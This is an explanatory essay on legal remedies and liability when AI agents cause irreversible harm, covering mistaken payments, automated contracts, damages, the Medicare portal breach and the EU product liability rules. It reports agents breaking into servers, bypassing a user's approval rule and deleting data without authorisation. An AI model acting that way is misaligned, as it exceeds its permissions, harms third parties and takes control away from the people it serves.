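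The new thresholds did little to help Knight Capital, a large US trading firm. On 1 August 2012 it installed new software on seven of its eight servers but missed the last one, where old code started sending unintended orders. In 45 minutes Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, and it lost over $460 million. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks, where the price had moved by at least 30%. The other trades were just as unintended, but their prices were plausible and the other parties had good reason to rely on them. If an agent makes thousands of slightly bad trades, they will therefore probably stand, even if the total loss is ruinous.

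### Money paid by mistake

A payer who owes nothing usually has a good claim to recover a mistaken payment, but the claim is harder when the recipient was a creditor. The Singapore International Commercial Court quoted the rule from a 2014 decision of the Privy Council, the London court that hears some Commonwealth appeals. Under that rule, a payer cannot recover money that discharges a contractual debt unless the mistake undoes the contract, but can in principle recover anything paid above the debt.

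The dispute between Citibank and lenders to the cosmetics company Revlon tested a similar New York rule. In August 2020, Citibank, which handled Revlon's loan payments, meant to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest. Three people approved the transfer, but Citibank instead sent about $894 million of its own money, enough to repay the whole loan. Citibank asked for the money back the next day. Some lenders returned their share, but others kept about $500 million.

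New York law lets a creditor keep a mistaken payment of a debt if the creditor did not cause the mistake and had no notice of it. The creditor does not have to show that it spent or otherwise relied on the money. A federal trial judge ruled for the lenders in February 2021, partly because the amounts matched Revlon's debt to the cent and the lenders had believed the repayment was deliberate. An appeals court reversed the decision in September 2022, holding that the lenders had no right to the money yet because the loan was not due until three years after the payment. The court also held that a reasonable investor would have been suspicious, since Revlon was in financial trouble and had given no notice of early repayment.

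Whether a company can recover a payment made by its agent could therefore depend on whether the debt was already due. Under New York law, a company whose agent pays next year's loan instalment today has a fair chance of recovering the money. If the agent pays an overdue invoice that the company had meant to leave until next month, the supplier can probably keep the payment.

### Statutes on automated contracts

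In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999 covers contracts made by software. *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, an analysis by the law firm Proskauer, says that every state except New York has adopted it. The Act defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts without a person reviewing each step. Two such programs can form a binding contract even if no person knows about it, and Proskauer reads the Act as generally making the user responsible for the result.

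Section 10 of the Act gives individuals a limited right to undo errors they make while dealing with someone else's electronic agent. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 10* is one enacted version. For example, a customer who types 1,000 instead of 100 on a shop's automated order page can undo the order if the shop's system offered no chance to prevent or correct the error. The customer must also report the error promptly, take reasonable steps to return anything received, and not have used or benefited from it. A seller can't remove this right in its terms, but it can avoid such reversals by showing a confirmation screen.

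The condition about benefit excludes many purchases of information. A customer who orders the wrong market report can return the file, but the Act treats having had access to it as a benefit.

Section 10 helps much less when a person's own agent makes the error. If a person asks for 100 items and the agent orders 1,000, the person made no error in dealing with the shop's system. The agent may also have clicked through the confirmation screen that was supposed to protect the person. Proskauer suggests that section 10 could still apply to misunderstood prompts and AI hallucinations. The most promising route, however, is a different rule in the section, which applies only if the buyer and seller agreed beforehand on a procedure for catching errors. If only the buyer follows that procedure, the buyer can cancel a mistaken order that the seller would have caught by following it too. Without such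 an agreement, the buyer has to rely on the contract and the ordinary law of mistake.

The Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the United Nations commission on trade law adopted in July 2024, deals more directly with agents' own errors (UNCITRAL, 2025). Under article 7, an automated system's action normally counts as the action of the person who uses it for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected. Under article 8, however, the other party cannot rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

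Suppose a café buys 100 paper cups a week, and its agent orders 100,000. If the regular supplier could see that the order made no sense, article 8 would prevent it from enforcing the contract. Article 8 would not help if an agent exceeded its user's private spending limit, because the shop could not have known about the limit. The article therefore helps only with errors that the other party could notice, which are probably a minority.

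Article 8 would not clearly have changed the result in Quoine. The price was absurd, but no one at B2C2 saw it before the company's software completed the trades. UNCITRAL considered a rule on how to determine a party's state of mind when a machine acts, but left the question to judges. The article also applies only if the parties have not agreed otherwise, so a seller could exclude it in its standard terms, which it cannot do with the US protection for an individual's error. Article 8 preserves trading platforms' own rules for reversing erroneous transactions. A model law has no force until a country enacts it, and article 8 is optional even for countries that enact the rest.

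### How final a payment is

Most people who want to reverse a payment never go to court. They ask their bank or card company, and the answer depends heavily on how the agent paid. These are the main rules in the United States:

| Payment method | How the payer can get the money back | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Credit card | The card issuer takes the money back from the merchant's bank, which is called a chargeback | Often about 120 days under card network rules |
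| Ordinary bank transfer (ACH) | The consumer's bank returns an unauthorised debit, or the sender's side reverses a duplicate or wrong amount | About 60 days for an unauthorised debit, five banking days for a reversal |
| Wire transfer | The sender's bank cancels the order | Until the receiving bank accepts it, and later only in limited cases, normally with that bank's agreement |
| Instant bank payment | The sender asks for the money back | Final within seconds |
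| Bitcoin | The recipient sends a new payment | Final in practice after about an hour |

A chargeback works without the merchant's consent because every merchant that takes cards has already accepted the network's rules. Wire transfers offer less protection, but they still involve identifiable banks and account holders whom the payer can sue. No operator can cancel a Bitcoin payment, but a court can order the recipient to return it if the payer can find the recipient. The Singapore Court of Appeal describes a Canadian case in which a company called Copytrack sent an investor ether instead of the company's own, less valuable tokens. The ether had passed to other people by the time of the judgment, and the court allowed Copytrack to trace and recover it, but Copytrack still had to find whoever held it.

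Card protection is also weaker for agent purchases than it looks. In an example from Proskauer, a user asks an agent for running shoes under $100 and it buys a pair for £250. US law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use, but only if whoever used the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority. A user who has given an agent the card details has given it some authority to buy, so the issuer may treat the purchase as authorised. If the shoes arrive as ordered and in good condition, the user cannot dispute the quality or delivery either. The law has not settled whether exceeding a private limit makes an agent's purchase unauthorised.

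Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, imagine a seller's agent that mistakenly sells a product for half its value. The seller would probably have to honour the sale, because a half-price offer looks like an ordinary discount and gives the buyer no reason to suspect an error. They also mention a company head who chose to honour wrong prices that his AI tools had quoted to customers.

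By late 2026 lawmakers had written few rules specifically for agent purchases. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a report for Singapore's digital regulator, IMDA, gives the views of a working group of Singapore lawyers. The group mostly thought that existing contract and negligence law could deal with many cases, but it left open who should bear a loss that nobody could have foreseen. The European Law Institute, an independent body that drafts model laws, published model rules on consumers' digital assistants in 2025. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) could give businesses standard terms, but the May 2026 version was a working draft that the institute had not approved.

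An older rule may be more useful to consumers in the European Union than any of these, because it lets them withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason. They don't have to show that the agent misunderstood them or that the seller noticed the mistake. Since June 2026, EU law has required online sellers to provide a withdrawal function on their websites. The right to withdraw does not cover custom-made goods, food that spoils quickly or hotel rooms for specific dates. If an agent books a non-refundable room for the wrong week, the user usually has to pay for it unless someone else agrees to.

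## Compensation and other substitutes for what cannot be restored

When nobody can reverse an agent's action, courts usually award money instead. According to *Remedies for Robots* (Lemley and Casey, 2019), damages are meant to put victims in the position they would have been in "but for" the wrong. For a broken contract, that means the position they would have been in if the other side had kept its promise.

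Compensation is easy to calculate for things that shops sell, because the victim can buy another. Many things have no replacement and no price. Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency (ASD, 2026) relays a news report about an AI assistant that booked gym classes further ahead than the gym allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's approval, and could not put the customer back. Nobody sells places on a gym waiting list, so a court could only guess what the lost place was worth.

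### Unique data and work

Courts usually value destroyed property at its market price. If it has no market, they may award the cost of remaking it or, if that is impossible, its value to the owner. In 1979 the Washington Supreme Court upheld an award of $7,500 to a family whose 32 reels of home movies went missing after they left them at a drugstore for splicing. The court refused to enforce a term on the receipt that limited the store's liability to the cost of blank film. The award was based on the films' value to the family, but the court said that such awards should not cover unusual sentimental value.

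In 2008, Germany's Federal Court of Justice considered a case in which an engineering firm lost business data after a child tried to install a game on its computer. If the owner can rebuild the data at reasonable expense, the person responsible owes that expense. Otherwise, they owe the value of what the owner lost, which a judge may have to estimate.

Rebuilding may recover only part of the data. In February 2026 OpenAI found gaps in the audit logs it keeps for customers, which record events such as the creation or deletion of a credential. Neither its cloud supplier nor its own systems had kept a full history of changes, so its engineers filled in what they could from other records. The loss of a log entry may not matter until years later, when that entry would have been the only evidence of a break-in.

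*The Market Value Rule of Damages and the Death of Irreparable Injury* (Luff, 2011) argues that courts contradict themselves about irreplaceable property. If someone threatens to destroy a family heirloom, a court may forbid it on the ground that no sum of money would be adequate. Once the heirloom is gone, the court generally awards its market value and treats that as adequate. Luff concludes that market value is too little for both irreplaceable belongings and land that the government takes. People whose data an agent has deleted nearly always reach court after the loss, when the market value rule generally applies.

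Sidak (2017) takes nearly the opposite view of business losses in *Is Harm Ever Irreparable?*, a lecture mainly about patents. Companies often tell courts that nobody can calculate the loss of a brand or a market share. Sidak finds this hard to believe, given modern statistics and the amount of data available. American courts also accept approximate figures if the evidence supports a reasonable inference. If there is no market price, they can estimate what a willing buyer and seller would have agreed on.

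Luff and Sidak disagree less than they seem to, because Luff is mostly concerned with things people value for their own sake and Sidak with things that earn money. A customer list is worth roughly what it helps a company earn, and Sidak is probably right that an economist could estimate that. His method fits the family's home movies badly. He accepts that an imagined negotiation produces no price if the owner's lowest price is more than the other side would pay, and few parents would sell the only film of their children for what a stranger would offer.

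Sidak's confidence also depends on having records. A company still has its sales figures after someone infringes its patent, but an agent that deletes a company's database may also delete the evidence of what the database was worth. Sidak also discusses another definition of irreparable harm, as harm that destroys value instead of transferring it from one person to another. Almost every deletion is irreparable by that definition, even if a court can calculate the loss exactly.

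### A lost customer database

Suppose an agent deletes the customer database of a small company that has no recent backup. Staff spend 300 hours rebuilding it from invoices and emails, which costs $24,000 at $80 an hour. The company also loses $15,000 of profit while it can't take orders properly. Its damages so far are $39,000, and some records are never recovered.

Even the $39,000 is open to argument. If the staff were on salary, the defendant may say that their 300 hours cost the company nothing extra. The English Court of Appeal addressed this point in a 2007 case, brought after a burst water main soaked a publisher's photograph archive. A company has to prove how much staff time it diverted and that this significantly disrupted its business. The court will then normally assume that the staff would otherwise have earned the company at least what they cost. The lost profit should exclude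 orders that customers only delayed by a few weeks. If a court finds the company a quarter to blame for having no backup, it may cut the award to $29,250.

An economist could estimate the value of the missing records by looking at the customers whose records survived. Suppose 400 customers are missing, similar customers bring in $50 of profit a year for two more years, and half of the 400 will come back without a reminder. The company then loses 200 customers worth $100 each, or $20,000, which raises the total to $59,000. If three quarters come back, the extra loss is $10,000. Nobody knows how many would come back, and a cautious judge might award nothing for this item.

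Courts sometimes award compensation for uncertain prospects. In a 1911 English case, a theatre manager denied one of 50 contest finalists a proper chance to compete for 12 acting jobs. The court upheld an award of £100 for the lost chance, although she might well not have won a job. A court taking a similar approach would award the company something for its missing customers, but probably nothing for the owner's notes on which customers like a phone call.

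### Privacy

Compensation for lost privacy mostly depends on the harm the exposure caused. In 2014 Australia's immigration department accidentally published details of more than 9,000 people in immigration detention. Seven years later the privacy regulator set bands of compensation for the 1,297 who had submitted evidence of harm. The bands for distress and similar harm started at A$500 for general anxiety or embarrassment and rose above A$20,000 for extreme cases. The other detainees got nothing, even though a government they had fled could have read their details too.

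Some courts award much less. In 2012 the US Supreme Court ruled against a pilot after federal agencies had shared information about his HIV infection. The Privacy Act allowed him to claim "actual damages", but the majority held that this meant financial loss, not distress. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court stopped a claim that sought the same sum for each of about four million iPhone users without proof of individual harm. Someone whose medical file an agent has sent to a stranger may therefore be able to claim very little, even if the disclosure clearly violated their rights.

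### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. The portal publishes totals for health spending and drug subsidies. The agent was an internal one without the safeguards of the company's public products. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes the events using emails and messages that the government later gave to parliament.

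Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent failed to get unpublished data from another health agency and turned to the portal. It found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page without a password. It read parts of program files and settings, created a small test file, and retrieved both public and unpublished data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August but did not email Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, until 10 September. The email went to an inbox for public tips, where staff noticed it about 36 hours later. For almost twelve weeks, anyone else could have found and used the same weakness.

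ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that, according to the government, the agent accessed no personal information. The unpublished data has since become public, and ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that it is unclear whether the breach broke any Australian law. No patient appears to have a privacy claim. The government still bore costs because its staff had to investigate, close the portal and move the data to safer systems. A court could value those hours like the 300 hours in the database example, but that figure would leave out any loss of public trust in Medicare.

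If the agent had read patients' records, the patients could have tried to sue under a right that Australia introduced in June 2025 for serious invasions of privacy. The invasion must be intentional or reckless. OpenAI says it did not intend the agent's actions, so patients would probably have had to show that testing such an agent without the usual safeguards was reckless.

Australia received mostly apologies and promises. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September, OpenAI apologised for both the access and its response. The company also promised money for cyber defences and a local response task force, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026). Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, responded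 by calling the company constructive and open in its dealings with the government since the breach became public.

On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised in person to a parliamentary inquiry. He promised immediate notice of future breaches, more monitoring during training, and a review of agent tests going back to November 2025 (Pearlman, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day on its wider review of such incidents and had notified over 100 organisations worldwide (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, 2026). Neither article mentions compensation.

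### Reputation

An AI purchasing agent might wrongly tell a company's suppliers that one of them is a fraud. If a customer then cancels a contract with that supplier, the supplier can claim the lost profit. Proving that someone never called because of the rumour is much harder, so the law often presumes some harm from a serious false accusation.

English judges use libel damages to compensate the claimant for distress, repair their reputation and show the public that the accusation was false. The award should therefore be large enough to convince a bystander who hears about it, but it does little for the claimant's reputation if the people who read the accusation never hear of the judgment.

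A claimant may get nothing if nobody believed the falsehood. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued because ChatGPT had falsely described him to a journalist as accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. The journalist had quickly found that the accusation was false, and Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual loss.

### Life and health

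An agent that cancels a hospital appointment or enters the wrong dose can injure someone. Courts then add up the cost of care, the lost earnings and a sum for pain. English judges choose the sum for pain from published ranges for each type of injury, which keeps awards consistent but can't establish what a year of pain is worth.

Most of the compensation for a death usually replaces what the dead person would have earned or provided for their family. In England, some close relatives can also claim a fixed sum for bereavement, which the government set at £15,120 in 2020. The original US compensation fund for the attacks of 11 September 2001 paid between $250,000 and $7.1 million for each death, depending mainly on the victim's earnings. It paid a flat $250,000 per victim for suffering, and $100,000 more for a spouse and each dependant. Kenneth Feinberg, who ran the fund, later recommended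 that any future fund pay every family the same amount.

Government agencies use a different figure to decide which safety measures are worth their cost. The US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $13.2 million in 2023. This "value of a statistical life" is based on how much money people give up to avoid small risks of death. If people give up $132 on average to avoid a one in 100,000 chance of dying, then 100,000 people together give up $13.2 million to prevent one expected death.

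Courts seldom use this figure to set compensation, and their awards are often much lower. Much of the gap is the value of life to the person who died, which no payment to relatives replaces.

### Remedies other than money

In 2001, the United Nations' International Law Commission set out the order in which a state that has wronged another must provide these remedies. The state must first make restitution, meaning restore the earlier situation, unless that is impossible or the burden would be out of all proportion to the benefit. It must then pay compensation for any financial damage that restitution does not repair. Finally, it owes satisfaction, such as an admission of the wrong or a formal apology, for any injury that neither has repaired.

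After French agents sank the Greenpeace ship Rainbow Warrior in New Zealand in 1985 and killed a photographer, the UN Secretary-General ruled that France owed New Zealand $7 million and an unqualified apology.

These rules apply between states, so they don't bind a company like OpenAI. American and English courts usually start with money. But the international order of remedies suits cases involving agents well, because it prevents a company from offering an apology when it could restore a backup. The company that lost its database should first get back whatever copy exists, then payment for the remaining loss, and then an honest account of what happened to the unrecoverable records.

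Corrections and apologies are most useful when they reach the people who received the original message. An agent's log can help because it may list every recipient of a false email. The privacy law that Australia introduced in 2025 lets a court order a correction, an apology or the destruction of material, in addition to damages. Some evidence suggests that admitting a mistake early also reduces disputes. After the University of Michigan's hospitals began disclosing errors and offering compensation without waiting for a lawsuit, the rate of new claims fell by about a third. The payments may explain much of that fall, so it is weak evidence for the effect of apologies alone.

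Deletion by recipients comes closest to restoring a secret. Under EU law, a company that has to erase personal data must also notify those it disclosed the data to, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. A recipient may already have copied the data or used it to train an AI model. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) dealt with such training in 2021 by making the photo app Everalbum delete facial recognition models built with its users' photos, as well as photos it had wrongly kept.

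Identity monitoring checks for signs that someone is misusing leaked personal details. After the credit agency Equifax exposed data on about 147 million people, its 2019 settlement offered free credit monitoring or, for people who already had monitoring, up to $125 in cash. The settlement set aside $31 million for the cash payments, enough to pay only 248,000 people in full. So many people applied for the cash that the FTC soon urged claimants to choose monitoring instead. Monitoring can catch a loan application made in a victim's name, but it can't help a victim whose employer has learned of an illness.

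The New South Wales (NSW) Reconstruction Authority combined several of these measures after a former contractor, not an AI agent, uploaded flood victims' personal data to an unauthorised AI tool. In *Northern Rivers Resilient Homes Program data breach*, the Authority apologised and promised to contact the people affected. In *Resilient Homes Program data breach*, it offered help from an identity support service and described regular privacy reviews.

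The victim of a breach can't easily enforce a promise to behave better. FTC settlements often bind a company for 20 years, with penalties for violations, whereas Kwon's promises to the Australian inquiry bind OpenAI only if a contract or law backs them. In November 2026 the Australian government announced a regulator with powers to penalise AI companies that breach safety duties or fail to report incidents quickly, as Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes. It also accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the breach. One suggests making it a crime for a company not to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by an AI model it developed. The recommendations set no reporting rule or start date, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out.

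### Punitive damages

Punitive damages are money beyond the victim's loss, meant to punish and deter. American courts award them for malice or conscious disregard of other people's rights or safety. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. English courts allow them only in narrow situations, such as when a wrongdoer expected to gain more than they would have to pay in compensation. German courts generally refuse to enforce the punitive part of an American judgment.

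The main economic argument for punitive damages is that many wrongs go undetected. Suppose victims discover and successfully sue over only one in four deletions like the one that cost $39,000. A company that pays $39,000 after each successful suit pays for only a quarter of the harm it causes. If it instead paid $156,000 per suit, of which $117,000 is punitive, it would pay for all the harm on average.

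Agents make this argument more relevant because some of their actions leave few visible signs. Kwon agreed at the inquiry that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. But by the same reasoning, a company that promptly reports its own agent's mistakes should pay nothing extra, because its chance of being caught is 100%. Making it pay extra would give it a reason not to report them.

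Lemley and Casey point out that a robot's owner or designer may have done nothing meaningfully wrong, and that the robot responds to a penalty only if someone has built that penalty into how it makes decisions. They suggest focusing less on moral guilt and more on systems that compensate victims without proof of fault. Critics also object that punitive awards are hard to predict and give the victim a windfall, while a regulator's fine goes to the public.

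These objections don't rule out punishing a human decision, such as leaving an agent's access unchanged after it has deleted a customer's data. It can be hard to tell which decisions deserve punishment. An automatically written summary in OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) says that developers reported unauthorised deletions despite earlier warnings from OpenAI about potential risks. A victim could cite such a warning as proof that the company knew about the danger, and the company could cite it as proof of care. Companies will publish fewer warnings if courts punish them for doing so.

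### Agreed sums

The parties to a contract can avoid much of this uncertainty by agreeing beforehand on the compensation for a loss. A company and the supplier of its AI agent might set $50 for each customer record that nobody can restore. If 400 records are lost, the supplier owes $20,000, and neither side has to estimate how many customers would have come back. A company that values its data unusually highly can ask for more, and the supplier can charge for the risk or insist on better backups.

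American courts generally enforce such clauses if the sum is reasonable in light of the expected or actual loss, particularly if the loss is hard to prove. English courts enforce them unless the sum is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest in having the contract performed. In 2015 the UK Supreme Court upheld an £85 charge against a driver who had overstayed free parking by 56 minutes. The car park operator had lost nothing from the overstay, but it had a legitimate interest in keeping spaces free for other drivers.

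A small customer may worry more about a sum that is too low. Cloud companies often credit part of the monthly fee when their service fails, and many contracts make that credit the only compensation for an outage. The receipt for the home movies similarly promised only the price of blank film. Agreed sums can also encourage carelessness, because a supplier may choose to pay $50 a record if that is cheaper than keeping backups.

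Contract terms on compensation bind only the people who agreed to them. If an agent sends a patient's file to a stranger, the patient has usually signed no contract with the agent's supplier, and so still has to prove the loss and find someone liable for it.

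## Who has to pay, and whether they can

IMDA's working group of lawyers tested existing law on a hypothetical case. Company Y sells a personal AI assistant that can operate a computer. Alice uses it for everyday tasks and keeps her personal details in a document stored with a cloud company, Z. She tells the assistant to ask her before it buys anything or takes any other action with serious consequences.

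She asks the assistant to sign her up for a popular class that opens for booking at midnight. Z's service is down for maintenance at that hour, so the assistant breaks into Z's servers to get her details. The break-in prolongs the outage, which costs Z money, and makes other customers' documents public. Some of those customers later lose money to identity thieves.

Judging by the log of its reasoning, the assistant decided that Alice should approve the break-in first, but went ahead because she was asleep and the class might fill up. Z had taken standard security measures. Y had warned users in its terms that the assistant might act unexpectedly, and had made them responsible for whatever it did.

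### Contract

A contract can settle in advance who pays. For example, if a company's agent buys supplies all week but staff check the purchases only on Fridays, the company can ask its suppliers for the right to cancel any order within seven days.

But Z's customers have no contract with Y or with the developer of the AI model, so they can't rely on any safety promises those companies made to each other. Z might sue Alice under their contract, but she probably has the least money of anyone involved and could have done the least to prevent the break-in.

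Companies with more bargaining power also use contracts to pass losses on. The model developer disclaims responsibility to Y, and Y disclaims it to Alice. The working group wondered whether a company should be able to escape responsibility for an outcome just by warning that it might happen. Singapore's Unfair Contract Terms Act already restricts some of these clauses.

### Negligence

Someone without a contract can sue for negligence. They have to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a reasonably foreseeable kind of loss. Each of these is difficult to show in Alice's case.

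Y has never dealt with most of Z's customers. Courts are reluctant to accept that Y owes a duty to everyone its assistant might affect, because that would be a duty to the whole world. But Y sells its product for use at scale and is expected to keep it secure, so arguably it should have people like Z's customers in mind.

It's also unclear who was careless. The tool that let the assistant click and type worked as designed. Alice gave a sensible instruction, and the working group thought a court should compare her with a "reasonable non-technical user", who couldn't be expected to watch the assistant all night. The model developer and Y may both have tested for unsafe behaviour and disclosed the remaining risks. Y seems the most likely to be held liable, because it left Alice to write the approval rule into her own prompt, and a court might find that a careful provider would have enforced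 approvals in the software around the model.

Even if someone was careless, Z has to prove that the carelessness caused the break-in. The break-in could have resulted from the model's training, Y's design, Alice's wording or a combination. The logged reasoning may be no better as evidence than the PocketOS agent's "confession", and the companies may treat their code and training data as trade secrets. Some members of the group thought it would be nearly impossible to pinpoint the fault. Others replied that courts already deal with complicated evidence and shared blame. Anat Lior, a law professor, similarly argues in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault without examining the car's data.

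Foreseeability is probably less of an obstacle than it seems, because courts generally ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it happened. In the working group's example, a company that deploys a trading agent may not expect it to steal from other people's accounts, but it can expect an agent to lose people money somehow. This reasoning is harder to apply to break-ins by a booking assistant, and the group was unsure whether a court would treat them as foreseeable.

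That defence has become weaker since the paper came out in May 2026. According to Axios, the Australian assistant that removed someone from a gym waiting list had allegedly hacked the booking system. Alice's assistant did something very similar. A provider that has read about such cases will find it hard to argue that nobody could have expected another one.

If everyone did take reasonable care, however, negligence law leaves the loss with Z and its customers.

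### Strict liability

Under strict liability, whoever caused the harm pays even if they were careful. Courts have long applied it to some dangerous activities. In the English case *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), a reservoir burst into a neighbouring mine, and the mine's owner recovered the loss without proving that the reservoir's owner had been negligent. Some of the Singapore lawyers thought the case was a useful parallel for an agent that escapes its instructions, but others did not want to call a personal assistant a dangerous thing.

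The main argument for strict liability is that victims don't have to find out which party was careless. The law could let Z claim from the model developer, Y or any deployer, and leave those companies to divide the bill. It could also name one company to pay first and recover shares from the others later. Z's customers should not have to wait while the companies dispute their shares, which could take years of technical evidence.

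One objection is moral hazard. If Y always pays, Alice has less reason to be careful about what she asks for. The law can reduce this by letting Y recover part of the money from a careless user. Some members of the group also worried that strict liability treats a developer that invested in safeguards the same as one that did not. That worry seems wrong if the safeguards work, because the careful developer will cause fewer accidents and pay less often. It is more convincing for accidents that no safeguard could have prevented.

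The more serious objection is that liability would be open-ended. Unlike a faulty kettle, which can burn down one house, an agent with internet access can harm people its provider has never heard of, and small companies may leave the market because they can't estimate what they might owe. The group discussed limiting strict liability to high-risk uses or to sales to consumers, capping the amount, or covering only victims within one or two "hops" of the agent. In Alice's case, Z is one hop away and the customers whose documents leaked are arguably two. A bank that lent money to one of the identity thieves would be further out and would have to prove negligence.

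The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if judges see AI as socially useful. But he expects negligence claims to push companies towards better testing, as they have in computer security.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

Product liability is strict liability for defective products. Singapore has only narrow rules of this kind, and they do not cover losses from AI. The European Union is about to go much further with the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) (Directive 2024/2853). It treats software as a product, including AI systems that customers use over the internet. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

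A company that develops an agent or sells it under its own name counts as the manufacturer. If a defective component, such as the model inside the agent, caused the harm, the component's maker is liable too, and the victim can claim full compensation from either. When the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also claim from its importer or its authorised representative in the EU. Free open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially, but a company that builds it into a product is responsible for its defects.

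The directive also makes claims easier to prove. Once a claimant shows that the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must also presume a defect or its causal link to the harm, provided the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The company can rebut these presumptions.

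A company can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. Makers of unpredictable agents will probably try this defence, though it is hard to use for a type of failure that researchers have already described. Makers remain responsible for defects in updates, and for failing to issue necessary safety updates, while they control the software. Providers of cloud-based agents usually keep that control.

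The directive compensates only people, not companies, so PocketOS could not have used it to recover its database losses. It covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage, and the destruction or corruption of data that the person does not use for work. If an agent deletes the family photos from a home computer, the owner can claim the cost of recovering them, but there may be no financial loss to claim if a free backup exists. The owner cannot claim for a deleted file that they used both privately and for work.

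The directive would also do little for the victims in Alice's case. Z is a company, so it cannot claim. Its customers suffered a data leak, which the directive leaves to data protection law, and then lost money to identity thieves, but the directive excludes purely financial losses. A customer might have a claim only if the theft had made them medically ill.

Purely financial losses are also the ones that shopping and banking agents are most likely to cause. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), JPMorgan Chase warned in October 2026 that customers who give their login details to an agent would bear the resulting losses.

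### When the directive takes effect

Directive (EU) 2024/2853 originally applied to products that reached the market after 9 December 2026. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed this to after 8 December. The old directive, from 1985, covers only products sold before 9 December, so without the correction a product launched on that day would have fallen under neither directive. Agents already on the market stay under the old directive, which does not mention software.

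EU countries have until 9 December to write the directive into national law, and many will be late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from late summer, lists only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished. Twelve other countries had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no known public progress. Germany's parliament has since passed its law, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) notes that Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December.

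A directive binds governments, so a victim in a country that misses the deadline for writing it into national law generally can't rely on it directly against a company. Judges there must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the victim may be able to claim compensation from the state for the delay.

The new laws will also differ in some respects. Finland will not allow the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, while Germany keeps it for most products. Finland and Sweden have proposed a lower threshold for presuming a defect, but Reed Smith doubts that the directive permits this.

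### Liability caps

A company that wins its claim may still recover very little, because most software contracts cap what the supplier has to pay. In 2025, the business terms of both OpenAI and Anthropic capped liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. Commercial contracts often lift the cap for deliberate wrongdoing or certain claims by third parties. Providers revise their terms frequently, so a customer has to check the version that applied to the loss.

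Suppose the small company that lost its customer database had been paying $20 a month for the agent under terms like these. Its provable loss was $39,000. Unless an exception applies, the cap limits its recovery to twelve months of fees, or $240, and the company bears the other $38,760 itself. If the cap counts only fees already paid and the company subscribed three months ago, it gets $60.

Providers have good reasons to cap their liability. A provider that charges $20 a month can't know whether a customer is using the agent to sort recipes or to manage a hospital's records, and without a cap it would have to charge every customer more to cover the riskiest ones. Large customers can try to negotiate a higher cap, but a company on a $20 plan rarely gets the chance.

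The EU directive does not let a company use a liability cap against an injured person. That protects the owner of the family photos, but not a business whose loss the directive excludes. A cap in Alice's contract with Y also does not normally limit what Z's customers can claim from Y. People outside the contract can therefore have a larger claim than the paying customer, if they can establish a duty of care.

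### The judgment-proof problem

Some defendants don't have the money to pay damages. The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1986 that this also makes them less careful, and called it the judgment-proof problem.

Suppose a firm has $100,000 in assets and its agent has a 10% chance of causing $1,000,000 of harm. A $30,000 precaution would cut that chance to 2%.

| | Without the precaution | With the precaution | Reduction |
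|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an accident | 10% | 2% | 8 percentage points |
| Expected harm | $100,000 | $20,000 | $80,000 |
| Expected payment by the firm | $10,000 | $2,000 | $8,000 |

The precaution prevents $80,000 of expected harm for $30,000, so society would be $50,000 better off. But the firm can't lose more than the $100,000 it owns, so the precaution reduces its expected loss by only $8,000, and it doesn't buy it. If the accident happens, the victims lose $1,000,000 and recover at most a tenth of it.

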